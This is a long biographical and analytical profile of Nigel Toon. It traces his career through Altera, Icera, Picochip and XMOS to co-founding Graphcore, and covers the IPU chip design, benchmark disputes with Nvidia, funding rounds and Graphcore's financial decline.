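# Nigel Toon, semiconductor entrepreneur and co-founder of Graphcore

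## Learning the chip business at Altera, Icera, Picochip and XMOS

Nigel Toon is a British engineer and executive, best known as the co-founder of Graphcore, a Bristol company that designs processors for artificial intelligence. He and the chip designer Simon Knowles founded it in July 2016, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in summer 2024. Toon stepped down as executive chair on 31 July 2026. In his farewell statement, *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (2026), he announced that he had co-founded BlankPage Capital, a venture capital firm for semiconductor and AI companies. As of December 2026, it is his main new venture.

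Graphcore was Toon's fifth chip company. He had spent about 13 years at Altera, a large American company, helped to start Icera, and then taken over as chief executive of Picochip and later XMOS, both of which other people had founded.

### How chip companies work and raise money

A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, so most new chip companies don't build one. These "fabless" companies design chips and pay other firms, known as foundries, to manufacture them. They still have to pay engineers for years before they have anything to sell, and they compete with bigger customers for the foundries' capacity.

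Altera, the first of Toon's employers covered here, sold programmable logic chips. Customers configure the circuits of these chips after manufacture, whereas the circuits of an ordinary chip are fixed in the factory. A firm that needs an unusual circuit for a few thousand machines can buy and configure a programmable chip instead of designing its own, which would cost far too much. According to Intel, which bought Altera in 2015, Altera began in Silicon Valley in 1983 and a year later introduced the first programmable logic device that a customer could erase and reprogram.

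A baseband processor is the chip in a phone or data card that encodes and decodes the radio signal. A smartphone also has an applications processor, which runs the operating system and the apps, and for years manufacturers often bought the two from different suppliers. Developers train and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly from Nvidia. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same arithmetic on many pixels at once, and neural networks need similar arithmetic.

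Young chip companies pay for their design work by selling shares. Each sale of new shares to investors is called a funding round, and rounds are named by letter, starting with Series A. The price of a round implies a value for the whole company. If investors pay $10m for a fifth of the shares, the post-money valuation is $50m, which includes the new $10m. This figure is calculated from the price of the shares sold, and doesn't mean that anyone has offered $50m for the whole company or ever will.

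### An engineering degree and thirteen years at Altera

Toon took his first degree, in engineering, at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, according to Analytics Insight's *Nigel Toon*. That profile also lists a Doctor of Science from the University of Bristol under his education, which is misleading because the doctorate is honorary. Bristol conferred it on 28 July 2023. Professor Michele Barbour gave the oration, *Nigel Toon* (2023), which went through his career company by company.

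He spent 13 years at Altera, where he set up a European business unit and grew it to more than $400m in annual revenue, according to *Nigel Toon*, a profile from Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups that he has advised. EM360Tech says he joined in 1989, which is consistent with 13 years there before he left to start Icera in 2002.

His first job there is harder to establish. EM360Tech has him starting in 1989 as vice president and general manager for Europe, and Barbour also describes Toon's career as beginning with a vice-presidency. Both almost certainly mistake his last title there for his first and leave out whatever he did before it. He left as vice president and managing director for Europe, which is close to the title EM360Tech gives, and a vice-presidency would be an odd entry-level post for someone who is supposed to have built the European unit in the years that followed.

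Toon learned mostly the commercial side of the chip business at Altera. To use programmable logic, a customer's engineers have to learn the supplier's design software and commit a product to it, sometimes for years, so the seller has to win over engineers as well as purchasing departments. Toon later said he brought experience of "the wireless and reprogrammable markets" to his first job as a chief executive.

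### Icera and the modem in software

Toon, Knowles, Stan Boland and the wireless specialist Steve Allpress formed Icera in April 2002, with Boland as chief executive. Boland and Knowles came from Element 14, a British company that made chips for broadband lines. The American company Broadcom had bought Element 14 in late 2000 for more than $600m, which largely explains why investors backed a new chip company in the slump after the dot-com boom. Icera's *New Semiconductor Startup Secures $10M from Top Tier Venture Capital Firms* (2003) announced a first round from Benchmark Capital and Atlas Venture, and Atlas had also invested in Element 14.

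Toon was Icera's vice president of sales and marketing, according to Clarke (2003) in *Former Broadcom, Altera execs form processor startup*, which also lists a fifth member of the founding team, the chip designer Steve Felix. Toon told Clarke that he liked "going after a large market, even if it is crowded", and that Icera wanted to start where the structure of the market was about to change. Icera released full technical details only to selected customers, under non-disclosure agreements, and said it did not expect to name any of them soon.

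Icera designed its own processor and ran the modem on it as software. Most other baseband processors combined a licensed processor core with hardware that could do only one job, because dedicated circuits use less power. Icera's approach let a manufacturer design a data card once, then adapt it to another operator's network or a faster standard by changing the software. Lal Shimpi (2011), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Icera, Adds Software Baseband to its Portfolio*, gave the example of a single Icera chip whose software could support 3G connections from 7.2 to 42 megabits a second, and 4G at 50. Icera also argued that its chips were smaller than competing ones and used less power. Lal Shimpi would not accept this without measurements, which seems right, because engineers expected a software modem to use more power.

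Icera did well in USB modems, which connected laptops to mobile networks, but not in the biggest market. Lal Shimpi found few of its chips in high-end smartphones. Toon was still in charge of sales and marketing when Icera (2007) promoted a new head of sales to work under him, and he then moved to run the Phone Business Unit. He left for Picochip in February 2009 and had been running another company for more than two years when Icera found a buyer. Biographies that go straight from "co-founder" to the sale omit this.

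### What Nvidia paid for Icera, and what it did next

Nvidia announced on 9 May 2011 that it would buy Icera for $367m in cash. Official biographies of Toon, including Graphcore's *Nigel Toon*, give the price as $435m. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, and Nvidia's accounts contain a likely explanation.

Nvidia's *Q2'12 Form 10Q* (2011), its quarterly report to the American securities regulator, records a total price of $352.2m in cash for Icera and a retention programme of about $68m, to be spent on Icera's employees over four years. The $435m figure probably combines that $68m with the announced price of $367m, since the two add up to it exactly. Boland's own figure of $430m, in *How Stan Boland built and sold companies to Broadcom, NVIDIA, and Bosch* (Norton, 2026), is close enough to have the same origin. The note on the purchase doesn't explain why the recorded price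 is lower than the announced one, but Nvidia kept to the lower number, and its *2012 Annual Review* (2012) calls Icera a $352m acquisition.

The $435m figure includes retention money, which goes to staff who stay on and not to investors, so it overstates what Icera's owners received. Boland told Norton that Icera had raised $250m and grown to 320 people. At the announced price, the company sold after nine years for roughly one and a half times what investors had put in. Icera had real products, but it returned far less on investment than its predecessor, Element 14, which by Boland's account had raised $13m and sold for $640m.

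In its accounts, Nvidia valued Icera's technology at $58.3m and unfinished projects at another $20.2m. It recorded $223.7m as goodwill, the part of the price above the value of the identifiable assets, and attributed most of this to Icera's workforce and the premium Nvidia had paid.

When Nvidia completed its purchase of Icera in June 2011, it planned to sell both main chips in a smartphone, adding Icera's baseband processor to its own applications processor, Tegra. It expected this to roughly double the revenue it could earn from each device. Nvidia's *2013 Annual Report* (2013) presented the combined product, the Tegra 4i, which was the company's first mobile processor with a built-in 4G modem. In May 2015 Nvidia announced that it would wind down the modem business, which then had about 500 employees, mostly in Britain and France. It would buy modems from other suppliers and concentrate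 on gaming, cars and cloud computing "like deep learning". In the financial year of the closure it took $131m in restructuring and other charges, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on the Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2016 Results*.

Nvidia closed Icera, the company Toon and Knowles had started, to put more effort into deep learning, the training of large neural networks. By then, Toon and Knowles were preparing to enter the same market, where they would soon compete with Nvidia.

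### Picochip

Toon first became a chief executive at Picochip, a Bath company that made chips for femtocells, small base stations that improve indoor mobile reception in homes and offices. Electronic Specifier's *picoChip appoints Toon as CEO* reported that he replaced Guillaume d'Eyssautier, who had been in charge for four years. The founders had already developed the technology, and Toon's task was to turn the company's lead in a young market into volume sales. Peter Claydon, one of the founders, welcomed him as the company moved "into high volume with femtocells".

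When Mindspeed, an American supplier of chips for telecoms networks, completed its purchase of Picochip in February 2012, it said Picochip had shipped more than a million chips and was the most widely deployed supplier in its field. The price was still modest. Mindspeed agreed to pay about $51.8m, plus an earnout of up to $25m in early 2013 that depended on results after the sale. The $51.8m consisted of $27.5m in cash and about 5.19 million new Mindspeed shares, worth $24.3m at the closing price on 4 January 2012 (ECN, 2012). The shares gave Picochip's owners about 15 percent of Mindspeed.

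Picochip led its market, but the market was too small to make the company valuable. Its technology remained in use after the company was acquired. Intel later bought Mindspeed's wireless business and used it in its work on 5G networks, according to Madni's (2024) *Viewpoint* profile of Rupert Baines, a former colleague of Toon.

### XMOS

Toon moved to XMOS as chief executive the same year. XMOS had spun out of the University of Bristol in 2005 to sell a microcontroller, a small processor that runs a single device such as an audio interface. Its microcontroller was based on work by university researchers under the computer scientist David May, and had several cores and suited jobs in which timing matters. By September 2012 Toon had hired new heads of product management and of sales and marketing, and a manager for a development centre in Chennai. He said in the company's announcement that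 he had "built the perfect team" (XMOS, 2012).

XMOS stayed independent under Toon. In 2016 he became chairman and handed over to his chief operating officer, Mark Lippett, who took the company towards chips for voice-controlled devices, according to New Electronics' *All change at XMOS*. Toon left the post of chairman in 2017. He was also a non-executive director of Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, until its sale that year.

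Picochip and XMOS sold to different kinds of customers, but both divided work among several processor cores on one chip. Graphcore's intelligence processing unit, or IPU, would later use the same approach with more than a thousand cores. XMOS also contributed more directly to the IPU by providing a place to build it.

### From a lunch in Bath to a separate company

Toon dates the idea for Graphcore to January 2012, over lunch with Knowles at the Marlborough Tavern in Bath. By then Nvidia had owned Icera for seven months, Mindspeed was about to take over Picochip, and Toon was between companies or close to it. For the next two years, by his account, the pair travelled to meet early researchers in artificial intelligence. Toon was running XMOS for most of that time. Many of the researchers later invested their own money in Graphcore, so the trips served as both market research and a first search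 for investors.

The work became more formal in February 2014, when XMOS (2014) appointed Knowles, a well-known processor designer, as chief technology officer and a member of its board, reporting to Toon. At XMOS, the two began to recruit a team for a different product. According to an unnamed person close to Graphcore, quoted by Clarke in *Graphcore machine learning startup already at “advanced stage”*, XMOS gave the project its seed funding, while the team developed its technology completely separately from XMOS's own.

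Incubating Graphcore inside XMOS gave the founders salaries, an office and two years to work on a design before they had to defend it to outside investors. It also put Toon in a delicate position, because he was chief executive of the company that was paying and a founder of the one that would benefit. Keeping the technology separate from the start would have made the eventual split easier, because the two companies had no shared designs to argue over.

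Graphcore became a separate company in July 2016, with Toon as chief executive and Knowles as chief technology officer, and came out of secrecy that October. Sources give different founding dates because work began before the company was separate. Tech City News' *Nigel Toon on how you can make your startup a success*, an interview from December 2016, gives 2014, the year the incubation began. In the same interview Toon, who by then had a staff of 40, dated the first thinking to about five years earlier, around the time of the lunch in Bath.

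## Designing a processor for AI and testing it

A neural network is a large set of numbers (parameters or weights), together with instructions for multiplying them by incoming data and adding up the results. Most of the multiplications are independent, so a chip with many cores can do them at the same time. Supplying those cores with numbers is harder, because processors usually keep most of a model in separate memory chips, and fetching a number from there can take far more time and energy than multiplying it.

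Toon and Knowles thought no existing chip handled this well. Knowles told Carr (2019), in *In Fierce AI Race, Everybody Wants This New Human-Like Chip*, that moving data between processor and memory was "very energy expensive", and that Graphcore wanted to mix the two on one chip. He also thought existing chips calculated too precisely. Carr reports that Knowles suggested this to an academic around the time of meetings in Cambridge in 2011 and 2012, and that the academic's students found they were using 64 bits per calculation where 8 would do.

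In Graphcore's *How to build a processor for machine learning*, an interview from about 2016, Knowles described AI models as graphs, or sets of connected points. Most points connect to only a few others, and he argued that GPUs suited only some of these models. He also thought it would be "foolish" to build the models then in favour into fixed circuits, because the field was changing quickly. The IPU therefore had to be programmable and good at irregular calculations that few people were yet doing, so its success would depend on research moving in that direction.

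Knowles and his engineers designed the chip. Graphcore's staff profile *Simon Knowles* gives him the title of "original architect". A few dozen engineers, mostly from the founders' earlier companies, simulated hundreds of layouts over three years before settling on one with 1,216 cores. Toon, whom Carr describes as the "more business-minded" founder, had helped decide what the chip was for after spending two years visiting AI researchers with Knowles. His job was then to run the company, raise money and sell the chip. He also made many of the company's public claims about the chip's speed.

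### How the IPU works

GPU cores work in groups, and every core in a group carries out the same instruction at the same moment on different data. This saves circuitry and works very well on large, regular blocks of numbers. It works badly when some cores in a group need to do something different, because the others have to wait.

The IPU has no such groups. It consists of tiles, each with one core and its own local memory, and every tile can run a different program without slowing down. A tile can read only its own memory directly, and the chip has no shared memory. The memory in each tile is SRAM, which is much faster than the DRAM in separate memory chips but takes up much more space per bit. *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2019), by Jia, Tillman and colleagues at the American investment firm Citadel, gives the most detailed independent description of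 the IPU.

Each tile holds six threads, or separate sequences of instructions, and switches between them in a fixed rotation. A thread often has to wait a few clock cycles for a result, and the tile can work on the other five in the meantime. Reading local memory takes six cycles, so a thread's data should be ready by its next turn.

All the tiles repeat the same cycle. Each tile computes using only what is in its own memory. The tiles then synchronise, meaning each waits until the others have finished. Then they exchange data over the chip's internal wiring, and no tile computes until the exchange is over. To multiply two large matrices, for example, each tile multiplies the portion it holds, waits for the other tiles, and sends its partial result to the tile that will add up the results in the next cycle.

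Computer scientists proposed this scheme, "bulk synchronous parallel" computing, in the 1980s. It prevents a tile from reading a number that another tile is still changing, a common source of serious bugs in parallel programs. The drawback is idle time. In an example Knowles presented at the Hot Chips engineering conference, the chip spent about 60% of its cycles computing, 30% exchanging and 10% synchronising, according to Cutress's *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog* (2021).

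Nobody could write and coordinate more than a thousand programs by hand, so Graphcore wrote software called Poplar to do it. A developer describes a model in a standard tool such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Toon (2020) explains in *Introducing 2nd Generation IPU Systems for AI at Scale* that Poplar turns this description into a graph of the calculations, the data and the communication between them. It then places the calculations on tiles, allocates memory and plans the transfers. It has to divide the work evenly because the slowest tile holds up all the others.

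### Three chips and their memory

Graphcore named its chips Colossus, after the wartime codebreaking computer at Bletchley Park. It sold two designs, and then Bow, an improved version of the second.

| | GC2 | GC200 | Bow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Tiles | 1,216 | 1,472 | 1,472 |
| Threads | 7,296 | 8,832 | 8,832 |
| Memory per tile | 256 KiB | about 620 KiB | about 620 KiB |
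| Memory on the chip | 304 MiB | about 900 MB | about 900 MB |
| Transistors | 23.6 billion | 59.4 billion | 59.4 billion in the processor itself |

About half the area of the GC200 is memory. Bow is a GC200 bonded to a second piece of silicon that delivers power, which lets it run faster at a lower voltage. Bow has no more tiles or memory than the GC200.

The GC2's 1,216 tiles each had 256 KiB of memory, for a total of 304 MiB (a kibibyte, or KiB, is 1,024 bytes). In 2019 Jia and colleagues thought this was enough for many of the models then in use. The GC200 had about three times as much, 900 MB, which can hold about 450 million parameters at two bytes each, a common format.

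OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model published a few weeks before Graphcore announced the GC200, has 175 billion parameters. Its weights take up 350 GB, which would fill about 390 of the new chips but fit on five of Nvidia's 80 GB A100 GPUs. In practice, both numbers would be higher, since a chip also has to store intermediate results, and training requires several extra numbers for each parameter. An IPU tile also has to store its program.

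Graphcore's solution was to add ordinary DRAM outside the chip. Toon announced that the M2000, a machine with four GC200s, could have up to 450 GB of memory, which is enough for GPT-3's weights. But the IPU then has to load the weights a portion at a time, the kind of fetching Knowles had set out to avoid. Toon also said this memory had a bandwidth of 180 terabytes a second, which can't be the speed of the DRAM. Knowles's figure for the GC200's on-chip memory was 47 terabytes a second, so four chips would have roughly the bandwidth Toon announced. Toon seems to have combined the DRAM's capacity with the on-chip memory's speed.

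Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM right next to the processor. Knowles argued at Hot Chips that 40 GB of HBM triples the cost of a processor, and that ordinary DRAM is fast enough to stream in the weights of a large model if the chip has plenty of on-chip memory. This argument is reasonable for training, where the chip can use each weight on many examples before it fetches the next. It is much weaker for a language model answering a single user, because the chip must read all the weights for each word or part of a word it produces. In *Graphcore IPU Intro*, a talk for physicists, Titterton (2023) compared the bandwidth of Bow's on-chip memory, about 65 terabytes a second, with 2 for the A100's HBM. Only a model that fits on the IPU gets the full benefit of that difference.

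Over time, fewer of the models customers cared about fit in the chip's own memory. That memory tripled between the GC2 and the GC200, while OpenAI's largest language model grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2020. SRAM takes up so much space that no redesign of the tiles could have added enough to keep up.

### What Citadel measured

Jia and colleagues wrote microbenchmarks, small programs that each measure one basic operation, to test 16 GC2 chips on eight boards. They compared the arithmetic results with those of the V100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2017. Graphcore lent them the system and checked the manuscript for mistakes, but did not pay for the work.

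To measure the delay in reading memory, they used a program in which each number read gives the location of the next, so the chip can't start one read before finishing the previous one. The delay was always six cycles, whatever order the program read memory in. Hand-written low-level code read memory at 30.7 terabytes a second across the chip, 98.6% of the theoretical limit, but simple loops in Poplar's C++ reached only about a quarter of it.

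To test the exchange, they had every tile send data to another tile, chosen at random, at the same time. Each transfer ran at about 6.3 gigabytes a second, almost exactly the speed of a single transfer on an otherwise idle chip, for a total of 7.7 terabytes a second. Between two chips on the same board, the rate was 55 gigabytes a second in each direction, about 140 times less than that total. The difference matters a great deal for a design that has to spread large models over many chips.

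The arithmetic results were mixed. In single precision (32-bit numbers), one IPU multiplied large matrices at 18.9 trillion operations a second, against 15.5 trillion for one V100 GPU. In mixed precision, which multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in 32 bits, the two chips had nearly the same theoretical limit, but the GPU reached 90.0 trillion and the IPU 58.9 trillion. The GPU could also multiply much larger matrices, roughly 50,000 numbers on a side in single precision, against 2,944 for the IPU.

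The team also ran convolutions, the main operation in image-recognition networks. The IPU tended to be faster when processing only a few images at once. It was far faster on ResNeXt, a network that splits its convolutions into many small groups, and 705 times faster in one layer. That ratio partly reflects how badly Nvidia's software handled the layer, since the V100 ran at well under a thousandth of its theoretical speed. The GPU was faster on most layers of VGG16, an older network with large, regular convolutions.

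Physicists found a similar pattern. *Studying the potential of Graphcore IPUs for applications in Particle Physics* (2020) compared a first-generation IPU with a similarly priced GPU that used twice as much power. When processing up to about a hundred items at once, the IPU was typically four to five times faster. Postdocs and PhD students with no experience of the chip wrote the software in less than six months, which also suggests the IPU wasn't especially hard to program.

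### Graphcore's claims against the A100

When Graphcore announced the GC200 in July 2020, it said that its own tests showed the chip to be up to 16 times as fast as the A100, which Nvidia had introduced that year (Kahn, 2020, *Startup Graphcore takes on Nvidia with latest A.I. chip*). Toon described Graphcore to Kahn as Nvidia's "main challenger".

The claim appears to come from a test on EfficientNet-B4, an image-recognition network. According to CRN's *Chip Startup Graphcore Takes On Nvidia A100 With New IPU*, Graphcore said eight M2000s could do the work of 16 DGX A100s, which are Nvidia servers with eight GPUs each. That is 32 IPUs against 128 GPUs, so each IPU did the work of four GPUs, not 16. EfficientNet also relies on small, separate convolutions like those in ResNeXt, so it was close to the best case for the IPU.

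Graphcore's benchmarks from December 2020 were more informative because they covered many models. Graphcore compared systems of similar price and power rather than systems with the same number of chips. ResNet-50 was an older image-recognition network that programmers had carefully tuned for GPUs. On it, an M2000 with four IPUs processed 2.6 times as many images a second as one A100, so the GPU was faster per chip.

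Graphcore then entered MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry body MLCommons that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed accuracy. Companies run the tests on their own systems, and the results go through peer review. In the "closed" division everyone has to use the same model and training method, while the "open" division allows changes.

In June 2021 Graphcore entered the IPU-POD16, a system of 16 GC200s, in the MLPerf training benchmark. In the closed division it took 37.12 minutes to train ResNet-50, against 28.77 for a DGX A100 with half as many chips. It took 34.49 minutes to train the language model BERT, against 21.69. Graphcore's *Raising the bar* still presented this as a victory, because the IPU-POD16 had a list price of $149,995 and Graphcore put the DGX at about $300,000. At those prices, the IPU system did 1.6 times as much training per dollar on ResNet-50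 and 1.3 times as much on BERT.

Comparing systems by price is reasonable, since buyers have no reason to care how many chips each one contains, but Graphcore chose a questionable price for the Nvidia system. ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Celebrates a Stunning Loss at MLPerf Training v1.0* (2021) objected that few customers paid that much, because other manufacturers sold servers with the same eight GPUs and large buyers negotiated. Graphcore's advantage disappears if the Nvidia system costs less than about $194,000 on ResNet-50, or less than about $239,000 on BERT. The year before, Graphcore had used a price of $199,999 for an earlier DGX A100. Graphcore's own customers may also have received discounts.

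*Performance at Scale* (Fyles and Iyer, 2021) reports that by December 2021 better software had cut Graphcore's ResNet-50 time to 28.3 minutes, just ahead of the DGX A100's 29.1. Nvidia objected that Graphcore was using 16 chips to its eight. According to AIwire's *Nvidia Still Dominates Latest MLPerf Results, but Competitors Are Making Some Noise* (2021), Nvidia also told reporters that it was 30 times faster than Graphcore. That number probably reflects the size of Nvidia's largest systems more than the speed of its chips. Nvidia had a better point about range, since it ran all eight tests and Graphcore's results covered ResNet-50 and BERT.

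Graphcore entered Bow in the MLPerf benchmark in June 2022. Fyles (2022) reported in *Baidu results underscore big MLPerf gains for Graphcore* that 16 of the new chips trained ResNet-50 31% faster than a DGX A100. The Chinese company Baidu confirmed Graphcore's BERT times by matching them in its own submission on Graphcore systems. But the A100 was already two years old, and each A100 still outperformed each Bow. TechInsights' *Gaudi2 Makes Impressive MLPerf Debut* called Bow "a modest improvement", while a new chip from Intel's subsidiary Habana had tripled its predecessor's speed. Nvidia's next generation of GPUs appeared in the training results that November, and Graphcore did not enter that round, according to StatNano (2022).

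Graphcore maintained that MLPerf didn't show what the IPU was best at. In The Decoder's *AI benchmark*, it said that copying Nvidia would be very difficult because "Nvidia already builds the best GPUs", and it pointed to graph neural networks, which process data such as social networks or molecules. Fyles cited a Twitter researcher who had found IPUs up to ten times faster on one such model. These advantages were real, but most of the money in AI went into large language models. Most of the arithmetic in those models is big, dense matrix multiplication, and Citadel had found the IPU slower at this than a 2017 GPU in mixed precision.

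### Whether Graphcore led the way

In his farewell statement of July 2026, Toon listed the features that he and Knowles had chosen at the start: many parallel cores with an exchange between them, matrix-multiplication units alongside vector units, as much on-chip memory as possible, and software that executes graphs. He wrote that many of these are now in the latest GPUs, but that Graphcore "led the way".

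This is wrong about matrix units. In May 2016 Google announced its Tensor Processing Unit, a chip built around a matrix unit. Nvidia's V100 had matrix units called TensorCores in 2017, a year before the GC2 shipped, and Jia and colleagues describe the IPU's units as "similar in purpose" to them. In the interview from about 2016, Knowles himself named Google's chip as the first of the new architectures. The founders may well have settled on matrix units earlier in private, but competitors couldn't have followed a design they hadn't seen.

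Toon's claim that Poplar is the world's first graph execution framework is also doubtful. He says Graphcore built it to work with TensorFlow, which Google had released in 2015 and which already represented models as graphs and executed them.

Toon has a better case on memory and the exchange. The GC2 had 304 MiB of memory next to its cores, while the largest cache on Nvidia's V100 held 6 MB. Nvidia has since enlarged its caches, and its H100 GPU of 2022 lets nearby groups of cores read each other's local memory directly, which resembles the exchange. But the general idea is much older than Graphcore. In the 1980s the Bristol company Inmos sold the transputer, a processor with its own on-chip memory and links to its neighbours. The transputer's architect was David May, whose later research led to XMOS.

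None of this is evidence that Nvidia took anything from Graphcore. Carr wrote in 2019 that Nvidia was making its GPUs less precise and "more like Graphcore's", but that only describes a resemblance. Toon offers neither an Nvidia engineer's account of learning from the IPU nor a licence for Graphcore's patents, either of which would be evidence of influence. Engineers who design chips for the same neural networks all have to limit the time and energy spent moving data, so they could easily arrive at similar solutions independently. Graphcore was early in putting hundreds of megabytes of memory beside the cores of an AI chip, but GPUs still keep large models in HBM.

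## Financing Graphcore, selling its chips and selling the company

In 2016 Toon and Knowles needed investors who would pay for years of work on a chip that might fail. Matt Miller, a partner at the American venture firm Sequoia Capital, said that a chip investor has to put in tens of millions of dollars before finding out whether the design works (Murgia, 2019, *UK start-up Graphcore aims to dominate AI chip industry*). Most venture firms preferred software. Google made the founders' job easier that May by announcing its own AI chip. Knowles emailed Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, to say "Thanks, mate," because he thought the announcement confirmed what he had been telling investors for years.

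### Six rounds of funding

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Series A | $30m | Robert Bosch Venture Capital | not announced |
| July 2017 | Series B | $30m | Atomico | not announced |
| November 2017 | Series C | $50m | Sequoia Capital | not announced |
| December 2018 | Series D | $200m | Atomico and Sofina | $1.7bn |
| February 2020 | Series D extension | $150m | Mayfair Equity Partners | $1.95bn |
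| December 2020 | Series E | $222m | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | $2.77bn |

Several early investors belonged to large companies that might use the chip. Samsung's venture fund joined Bosch's in the first round, according to Amadeus Capital Partners' *Graphcore secures $30m to accelerate artificial intelligence* (2016). The second round brought in well-known AI researchers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. In *Big names in machine intelligence join Graphcore’s new $30 million funding round*, Toon (2017) wrote that they were "what everyone is really excited about". Their names helped him with other investors, but the researchers were investing their own money and had not committed their employers to buying anything.

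Sequoia invested after meeting chip teams in the US, Europe, Israel and China, and Miller joined Graphcore's board. In Sequoia's *Partnering with Graphcore*, Miller wrote that Graphcore was the furthest along of the new companies and that its first IPU was 100 times faster than a GPU. The chip was not due to launch until 2018, and Citadel's tests later found nothing close to that advantage in matrix multiplication.

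Microsoft and BMW's venture arm joined as investors in the Series D. The law firm Orrick (2018), which advised Graphcore, specified that the $1.7bn valuation was post-money. This explains why Murgia gives $1.5bn, the value before investors added their $200m.

*Graphcore secures additional $150 million in new capital* (Toon, 2020) announces the extension at a valuation of $1.95bn, and *Mayfair et al. in additional $150m series-D for Graphcore* (Bondarenko, 2020) names Mayfair as the lead investor. If the $1.95bn is also post-money, investors had raised their valuation of the existing company by only about 6% in 14 months. Ten months later, Series E investors valued Graphcore at about $2.55bn before the new money, roughly 30% more than in February.

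About $700m is a safe figure for the total Graphcore raised. The six rounds add up to $682m, close to the $684m that Turing Post (2026) gives and consistent with the "more than $600m" that Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, quoted from the database Dealroom. But the Series E announcement, Ontario Teachers’ Pension Plan's *Graphcore amasse 222 M$ dans une ronde de financement de série E*, gives a total of more than $710m. Graphcore's earlier running totals, over $300m in 2018 and over $450m in February 2020, match the announced rounds, so the extra $28m or more probably arrived later in 2020, unannounced. An interviewer at the research firm Third Bridge put the total at around $730m but gave no breakdown.

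### A new chip for customers who already used Nvidia's

Toon had to persuade customers to change their software as well as their hardware. By the time the IPU went on sale, AI developers had spent years writing programs for Nvidia's GPUs, often using CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. A program written directly in CUDA does not run on an IPU. A developer who had used only a standard tool such as TensorFlow had less to rewrite, but still had to check that Graphcore's Poplar software supported every operation in the model, that the model fitted in the chip's memory, and that it reached the same accuracy. An Nvidia customer could avoid this work by buying the next Nvidia GPU.

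Poplar was also incomplete when Graphcore began general sales. Toon wrote in *Microsoft and Graphcore collaborate to accelerate Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it worked with TensorFlow, but that PyTorch users would get only initial support that year and the advanced features in early 2020. Many AI researchers were using PyTorch by then.

The customers who did well had problems that suited the chip. The French search engine Qwant reported that IPUs ran its image search 3.5 times faster using ResNeXt, the same type of network on which the IPU had done well in Citadel's tests. Citadel and the investment firm Carmot Capital were early customers. Dell sold a server with 16 IPUs, and the cloud company Cirrascale rented them out. These were useful references, but none of them was likely to order tens of thousands of chips, as Microsoft could.

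### Microsoft

Graphcore (2018) said it had shipped its first products to early customers that year and earned its first revenue. By Toon's account, it had been working with Microsoft since at least 2017. In January 2019 Murgia reported that Microsoft would test the chips internally on some of its products. Her sources also said that DeepMind was testing the chips, but DeepMind denied this.

In November 2019 Microsoft began a preview, or trial, of IPUs on Azure, its cloud computing service. Customers had to apply, and those working on language models got priority. Toon reported that Microsoft and Graphcore developers had trained BERT Base, the smaller version of BERT, in 56 hours on 16 IPUs. Microsoft was also expanding its Nvidia service. Its announcement of the IPU preview, *New Azure HPC and partner offerings at Supercomputing 19*, included a preview of Nvidia machines that ran CUDA programs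 and could form "supercomputer-sized clusters". Six months later Microsoft said it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs.

UKTN's *Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value* (2022), citing The Times, reported in October that the supply deal with Microsoft was over. An unnamed investor said customers wanted Nvidia's technology "because it's the safe bet".

Sifted has described the Microsoft deal as worth $1bn. That figure must have reflected hopes for future orders, because Graphcore's total revenue from 2019 to 2022 was less than $30m. Microsoft's purchases were therefore a tiny fraction of the deal's reported value, and when Graphcore lost the deal, it mainly lost the growth that Toon had promised investors.

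### The forecast and the results

In January 2019 Toon told Murgia that Graphcore would earn more than $50m that year and, at its current rate of growth, reach a "$1bn run rate within five years". A run rate is recent revenue, such as one quarter's, scaled up to a full year. Sifted's *Graphcore cofounder exits company one year on from SoftBank acquisition* (2025) reports this as a forecast of $1bn in revenue in 2024, which is slightly stricter than what Toon said. Growing from $50m in 2019 to $1bn in five years would have required growth of about 80% a year. Graphcore had earned its first revenue only in 2018, so its growth rate at the time was little evidence for the forecast.

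| Year | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $10m |
| 2020 | less than $10m |
| 2021 | $5m |
| 2022 | $2.7m |
| 2023 | about $4m |

Graphcore's 2019 revenue, as reported in XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* (2024), was a fifth of Toon's forecast for the year. In February 2020 he called the outlook for that year "extremely positive", but revenue fell. At the end of 2020, Series E investors valued the company at 277 times its 2019 revenue. Five years after the forecast, annual revenue was about $4m, or 0.4% of $1bn.

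Graphcore's costs did not fall with its sales. According to The Stack's *SoftBank gives soft landing to struggling UK AI chip maker Graphcore*, it had operating costs of $206.8m in 2022. That was about $77 for every dollar of revenue. Its pre-tax loss grew by 11% to $204.6m.

### Cuts and the going-concern warning

Graphcore proposed job cuts in September 2022. The company blamed an "extremely challenging" economy and said it still had "significant cash reserves" (Clarke, 2022, *AI "unicorn" Graphcore set to cut jobs*). It closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea and cut staff in Britain and the US (UKTN, 2023). Headcount fell by 21% to 494.

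In early 2023 Meta hired the team that had been developing Graphcore's AI networking technology, which connects chips to each other. These connections mattered especially to Graphcore because the IPU had limited memory. That November Graphcore stopped selling in China and laid off most of its staff there, citing new American export controls. The company had opened a Beijing office in 2018, and Sequoia had offered to help it build a team in the country.

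Graphcore had expected to hold more than $440m in cash after the Series E. Two years later, at the end of 2022, it had $157m in cash and short-term investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK's Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023). The company warned in accounts filed in October 2023 of "material uncertainty" over whether it could continue as a going concern, meaning a company expected to be able to pay its debts for at least the next year. Data Center Dynamics' *Graphcore's losses grow, AI chip company seeks new funding to survive* reported that it needed new money by May 2024. To make $157m last that long, it could use up only about $10m a month.

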